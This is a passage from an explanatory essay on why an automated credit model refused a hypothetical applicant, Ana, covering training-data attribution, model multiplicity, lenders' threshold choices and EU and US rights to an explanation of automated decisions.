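| Image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| Later training of a 2-billion-parameter language model (Ilyas and Engstrom) | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Full training of an 86-million-parameter language model (Lee and colleagues) | MAGIC, with growth limited | 0.17–0.22 |
| 100-step stretches, 152-million-parameter language model (Lee and colleagues) | MAGIC | 0.86–0.99 |

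Even accurate scores may hold for only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random choices or the training settings, the new ranking of individual blocks of text barely correlated with the old one (0.09 at most). Patterns for whole kinds of text did carry over. After all the worked examples of arithmetic were removed from one stage of training, a model solved none of 200 test problems, but it solved 148 when the same amount of text was removed at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably explains part of the difference. *f-INE* (2025) shows that shuffling the training examples can be enough to change a score. One example had a high influence when the network saw it early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

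A highly ranked training example may also lack the expected property. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences should matter. They then checked the ten sentences each attribution method ranked highest. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. The best result was 30% for the agreement of words like "himself" and "herself", and 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were less directly related. For a fact about Paris and France, for example, a sentence might mention only Paris.

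Researchers can also trace part of a network, rather than an output, back to the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) does this for components that help language models continue repeated patterns. The most influential texts included repetitive computer code and mathematical markup. Removing high-influence texts, up to 10% of the training texts, delayed or weakened these components, while removing as many at random had little effect. But the components eventually became about as strong either way, so Chen, Luo and Pan call the components' formation a collective property of the data. Engineers could use the same approach to ask which loans produced a "thin credit record" circuit, and might find that no particular group of loans was necessary.

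### The 1,200 borrowers

Suppose these methods work well on the lender's network. Removing any one of the 200,000 loans would change Ana's estimate by about a thousandth of a percentage point. The past borrowers include 1,200 people who had short files and defaulted. If the lender retrained the network without them, Ana's estimate would fall from 9.1% to 7.5%, and she would get her mortgage. Removing 1,200 loans at random would leave it at about 9.1%.

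"Because of those 1,200 people" is therefore true in the sense that they made the difference together, though none did individually. If each contributed equally and the effects simply added up, removing any 825 or so of them would bring Ana's figure down to 8%. Their identities don't matter, just as the exact shade of red didn't matter to the pigeon Sophie. "People with short files have defaulted more often on our loans" would explain what matters about them without naming anybody.

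The explanation also leaves out the borrowers with short files who repaid. Removing them would raise Ana's estimate. Deleting only the people who defaulted would train the network on data in which everyone with a short file repaid, so Ana would predictably do better.

Attribution would be more useful if it showed that the 1,200 had something else in common. Suppose most of them borrowed through one dishonest broker who exaggerated their incomes. Ana could then argue that the network had learned to penalize short files because of the broker's fraud. To discover this, someone would have to examine the loans themselves, and perhaps the social conditions that shaped them.

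### The objection to being judged on others' records

Ana has never missed a payment. She might object that the lender is holding the conduct of 1,200 strangers against her.

The usual reply is that every use of evidence about a person generalises from other people. If Ana had missed three payments, the lender would count them against her because people who miss payments often go on to default. A loan officer who interviewed her for an hour would interpret her answers based on experience with other applicants. If it were unfair to learn from other people's conduct, nobody could fairly assess a borrower.

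This is a good reply to the broad objection, but Ana can make a narrower one. Missed payments would at least be something she had done, whereas a short file mostly shows that she has not had much time to build one. Renée Jorgensen, a philosopher who writes about police use of crime statistics, argues that a right to be "treated as an individual" allows statistical prediction but requires that people can anticipate which facts will count against them and act to avoid them. The right also rules out treating unchosen characteristics, or signs of unjust disadvantage, as evidence that someone has broken the law.

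The same limits may not apply to a lender, because a mortgage refusal is not an accusation. If they did, it would be questionable for the lender to rely on the length of Ana's credit file, since she can only lengthen it by waiting.

She could also say that the lender compared her with the wrong people. She has a short file, but she also earns 52,000 and may have repaid loans abroad, and the groups of people who share each of these traits may default at different rates. People who ask for individual treatment often want the decider to consider more facts, and the lender could do that. But each added fact leaves fewer similar past borrowers to learn from, so more individual treatment would rest on weaker evidence. If only 30 past borrowers closely resembled Ana, one extra default would raise their default rate by more than three percentage points.

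### A hundred equally accurate networks

Before training begins, software sets the weights at random and usually shuffles the examples. A number called the *random seed* determines both. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks on the same loans with different seeds. All 100 are equally accurate, but 63 would refuse Ana and 37 would approve her. Nothing about Ana or the past borrowers explains why the lender happened to use one of the 63, so the seed is part of the answer to "why me?"

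In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should account for the randomness of training. The data determine how likely each possible network is, and the random seed selects one of them. Some training examples hardly change the average output but greatly change how much outputs vary between runs. In Ana's case, the past loans explain why a refusal was more likely than an approval, but they don't fully explain why she was refused.

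Researchers use the term *model multiplicity* for the existence of many models that perform equally well. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure its effect on a person by *self-consistency*, the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about that person. If a models refuse someone and b approve, out of N altogether, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2ab / (N(N − 1))

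Ana's self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 63 × 37)/(100 × 99), or about 0.53. It would be about 0.5 if each network's decision were random, with equal odds of either outcome. If all 100 networks would approve Ben, his self-consistency is 1.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on different samples of records from COMPAS, the American criminal-justice tool. They measured self-consistency, the probability that two such models make the same prediction about a person. It was below 0.7 for about half the people tested and about 0.5 for nearly a quarter, whose predictions were therefore essentially arbitrary.

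Models that weigh the same facts differently can still agree about most people. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. They built 78 similarly accurate models, which gave quite different weights to the same facts about a prisoner. On average, a pair of models agreed on 91% of people, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff.

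Chance also affects the records. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that in fields such as lending, the outcomes in a dataset are one random draw from those that could have occurred. Some of the 1,200 borrowers might have repaid if their employers had kept them on for another year. The lender would then have had different records, and perhaps a different estimate for Ana, even with the same seed.

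When a person makes the final decision, chance differences between models need not affect it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw a score from one model or the other, chosen at random, and a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters. Ana's lender, however, applies its 8% rule automatically, so a different seed could reverse her refusal.

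### Whether "no particular reason" is an answer

If Ana asks why the lender used a network that refuses her rather than one that approves her, the correct answer may be "no particular reason." That answer corrects her assumption that something about her decided the outcome. The lender can still explain how its network arrived at 9.1%, but it should not suggest that every equally good network would have refused her.

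The same words can also support a complaint. Ana's lender gave her 9.1% as a measurement of her risk, with no indication that another seed might have put her below 8%. A defender of the lender could reply that every system has close calls, and that two loan officers might have disagreed about Ana too. People even accept lotteries when several applicants have equal claims, but the organisers of a lottery tell them that chance will decide.

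Chance also affects any advice the lender gives Ana, because the steps that would lead to approval can depend on arbitrary choices in building the model, as *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes. She could try another lender, but that would help only if its model were different.

The lender could reduce the role of chance by averaging the 100 estimates, though Singh and Castillo warn that combining models makes a decision harder to interpret. Or it could use Cooper and colleagues' method, which makes no prediction when the models disagree too much, and send Ana's application to a loan officer.

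Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and they accept that it misses more people who later reoffend. The principle is harder to apply to mortgages. The lender would approve Ana, because 37 networks approve her, but it would take on more bad loans. Training more networks would also lead it to approve more people, since each new network might approve somebody whom the others reject.

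The lender would have to know that the networks disagree before it could apply any remedy. Complete knowledge of the network it uses would not reveal this, because that network's weights don't describe the other 99. The lender could find out by retraining, even if it understood none of the circuits.

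## The institution's choices and the explanation the law requires

Chance may have determined which of the 100 equally accurate networks assessed Ana. But people at the lender decided that a network should assess her, what it should predict and how much risk was too much. Even an engineer who knew every weight in the network could not learn from the weights why they made those decisions.

### What people at the lender decided

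The lender chose to predict whether borrowers would default. It could instead have predicted how much money it would lose on each loan, which depends on the resale price of the home as well as on the borrower. Perhaps it had good records of defaults but poor records of resale prices.

The 8% cutoff might come from a simple calculation. Suppose the lender earns 4,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 46,000 on one that ends in default. If p is the probability of default, the lender breaks even when

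4,000 × (1 − p) = 46,000 × p

which gives p = 4,000/50,000, or 8%. On loans with a 9.1% risk, like Ana's, it would lose about 550 on average. If each default cost it only 36,000, the break-even point would be 10%, and it could have approved her. But somebody could also have copied 8% from a competitor or picked it because it sounded prudent.

The lender also chose to decide applications by the estimate, perhaps to save on staff or because loan officers had been inconsistent. Its procedures determine who can overrule the result. At another lender, a branch manager might be allowed to approve applicants with estimates of up to 10%. Part of the explanation for a refusal there would be that no manager had looked at the file.

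### Causes in the wider society

Other causes of Ana's refusal lie outside the lender. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, propose *socio-structural explanations*, which explain a model's outputs partly by the society where people build and use it. They use "social structures" to mean lasting arrangements, such as institutions, laws, economic systems and norms, that widen or narrow what people can do.

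They borrow an example from Garfinkel, the philosopher who used the Willie Sutton story. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. She gets it because her exam is the best and the teacher's rule allows only one A. The quality of her exam does not fully explain her grade, because other students may have written good exams too.

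Their main case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because Black patients had worse access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated their needs.

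Smart and Kasirzadeh expect that an explanation of the model alone would show that past costs strongly affected the scores, but not why low costs were a poor sign of good health among Black patients. People need the second explanation to choose a remedy, such as training the algorithm to predict something closer to illness.

Ana's short file might have a similar explanation. Suppose the credit bureaus in her new country do not accept records from abroad, so newcomers start with an empty file however reliably they have repaid. "Your file was short" and "lenders here ignore what you did before you arrived" would then both be true, and the bureaus could change the practice that the second statement describes. But the second statement would not explain why the lender refused Ana and approved another newcomer with a larger deposit, so it adds to the explanation about her application rather than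 replacing it.

Such explanations also need evidence. The hospital case is persuasive because Obermeyer's team had data on both costs and illness. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that socio-structural explanations require sociological expertise and are not useful in every situation.

### Justifying the whole system

Some of these choices affect everyone the system assesses, so the people responsible could defend them once, in public. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments should do this when they use machine learning. She distinguishes five things officials might have to justify, and the table applies them to Ana's lender.

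| What needs justifying | Question for Ana's lender | Where to look for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The decision in one case | Why was it appropriate to refuse Ana? | Her application, the network and the lender's policy |
| The decision rule | Why does a short file count so heavily? | The network and evidence about borrowers |
| The target | Why predict default? | The people who chose it |
| The training | How well did the network learn to predict default? | Training records and tests on other loans |
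| The effects on society | Who gains and who loses from the system? | Lending figures for different groups |

Counterfactual explanations and disclosures about a model mostly concern individual decisions and the decision rule. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the model's target, its training and its effects on society, and to defend them by appealing to values citizens can debate. She calls this a *system-level justification*.

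One of her examples comes from the United Kingdom, where the government cancelled school-leaving exams during the Covid-19 pandemic and assigned grades with an algorithm that relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Telling one student what ranking would have earned a better grade would not have revealed this pattern. People could trace it to particular choices because the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

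Pamuk also argues that counterfactual advice gives people more power to get what they want, but gives the decider more power over them too. She imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to comply, without knowing why these changes mattered or whether anyone had considered their interests. Human officials give such advice too, but parents can argue with them.

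This danger is real, but some of it comes from giving people only one or two options. Pamuk herself says that a complete set of counterfactuals need not be a problem. The lender could show Ana the whole range. By the simple rule fitted earlier to her case, one more year of credit history combined with a loan-to-value ratio one and a half points lower would bring her just under 8%, as would many other combinations. Complete knowledge of the network would help the lender check that it had not missed any. Ana could then choose for herself, though she would still be adapting to a standard she had no part in setting. Much of the lender's power over her comes from her need for a mortgage, which she would have even if the lender gave her no advice.

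Pamuk has a different worry, that only experts can interpret what they find when they open up the model. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania published a great deal about a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased, and by Pamuk's account county officials never publicly justified their aims to the families most affected. Mechanistic interpretability could make this problem worse, because even fewer people can interpret circuits.

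Her argument is about democratic governments. A private lender does not answer to voters, so the argument applies to Ana's lender mainly through laws and regulators. Like the published goals that Loi and colleagues recommend, a system-level justification would also not reveal a mistake in Ana's own file.

### The €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. They can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", and in many cases they can also contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified how much a company has to explain.

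A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, which rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The firm sent her a score, said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that everything else was protected as a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. The firm still gave her nothing more, so she asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling.

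The Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received appeared to be false. Her score indicated very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had apparently found her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert advised the court that CK needed the mathematical formula and the value the firm had given her on each factor. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

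The Court of Justice held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that the Vienna court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. It reasoned that people cannot contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it.

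The firm also could not refuse simply by citing trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

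In Marr's terms, the Court required something like a summary of the algorithmic level, and a record of weights and activations would fail its test. If the GDPR applied to Ana's lender, the lender could probably comply by telling her that it estimated her risk of default from her income, loan-to-value ratio and credit file, that it refuses anyone whose risk is above 8%, and that it would have approved her with a six-year credit file. Nothing in the judgment clearly requires the lender to defend the 8% threshold or its choice to predict default.

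### The AI Act and the American rule

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's "main elements". It covers decisions that organisations make using the output of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. An explanation of the system's role would also have to cover more than the network itself, so Ana's lender would presumably have to tell her that it refuses everyone above 8% without consulting a person.

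It is unclear whether people refused credit can use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies credit assessment as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections and applies only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that its system does not yet count as high-risk and that it therefore owes no explanation.

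The GDPR may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes took effect.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that an applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score, so "your estimate was above 8%" would not be enough. Under the official commentary on the rule, lenders must give the actual reasons, even if the applicant might not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness, but they do not have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. An American lender could therefore give Ana "length of credit history" as a reason without telling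 her that six years would have been enough.

### Whether people should have a right to an explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to explanations, whatever the law says. Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right in an interview, Stanford HAI's *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020). Her example is Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. She thinks the story horrifies readers partly because he is innocent, but also because he cannot respond to a charge he does not know. When a bank refuses people without giving reasons, they likewise have no basis for objecting.

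Vredenburgh calls this a right because even a system that is better for society overall may wrong an individual, who could then insist on a redesign. She accepts that explanations have drawbacks, and that a complex algorithm might make fairer decisions than one people can explain. She also thinks the explanation decision-makers owe people varies. An employer, for example, might owe a rejected applicant only a broad outline.

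Vredenburgh's argument entitles Ana to the information she needs to respond to the lender's case against her. If the lender tells her that it counted a three-year file against her, she can produce the missing account or her record of repaying loans abroad without needing a circuit diagram. But Vredenburgh also suggests that people could have representatives who obtain and interpret such information for them. A representative who suspected that the network had used Ana's birthplace might need access to the network's internals.

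Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right. They consider explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions, explanations of whole systems, and explanations grounded in public reason, the idea that those in power must justify themselves in terms citizens can accept. They conclude that a right to any of these would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies.

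Some of what could have gone wrong in Ana's case supports them. She needs to see her data to find a missing account, and the Court of Justice treats access to the data as separate from an explanation of the logic. If the network disadvantages newcomers as a group, a regulator might discover it sooner from repayment figures, as Taylor's focus on outcomes suggests. On this view, lenders and regulators might use mechanistic detail when it helped, but nobody would owe it to Ana.

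Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision about an individual. Their claim that these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right is less convincing. Even if most appeals against court judgments fail, the right to appeal protects the people who should win, and nobody can pick them out in advance. Rarity is a stronger objection when a right takes a lot of work to honour. A clerk can quickly find out which facts made a difference to Ana's refusal, while a mechanistic investigation of every refusal would take far more work. The case against a right to mechanistic detail is therefore much stronger than the case against a right to a short explanation.

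### Checking that the stated reasons are true

Both the European judgment and the American rule require the real reasons, but a lender that doesn't know what its network has learned could give false ones by mistake. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, doubts that methods such as LIME are accurate enough to help people overturn unfair decisions, because they only approximate a complex model. He would restrict full automation to models simple enough to trace, and would not automate predictions about people's future choices, such as whether they will default. Mechanistic interpretability might offer an alternative to the first restriction if it let researchers trace complex models reliably.

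People can often disprove a stated reason without mechanistic transparency. CK did not need a circuit to see that a very good credit rating was inconsistent with a refusal. If Ana's lender claimed that 8% was its break-even point, its accounts might show that the true figure was 10%. Anyone who checked the hospital algorithm's training target would have learned that it was cost, not need.

Mechanistic evidence matters when a false reason fits everything people can observe from outside. Suppose the lender says that Ana's short file raised her estimate, but the network actually inferred from the short file that she was born abroad and raised the estimate because of that. If a clerk resubmitted her application with a six-year file, the network might infer that she was born locally and lower her estimate, which would appear to confirm the lender's reason. An engineer who changed only the network's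 representation of birthplace could tell which reason was true. The distinction could matter in court because the GDPR restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which birthplace may reveal.

The Court's procedure for trade secrets suggests a way to organise such checks, although the Court did not order this. The lender would give Ana a short explanation and give the network to the data protection authority, whose engineers would check whether the explanation was true. This would spare Ana from having to read a circuit and the lender from having to publish its model. The authority would have to try more than one method, since Mahale found that reasonable choices of method can produce different statements about the same model. It would also need its own engineers because, as Pamuk points out, the experts governments hire to interpret a system often work for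 the company that designed it.
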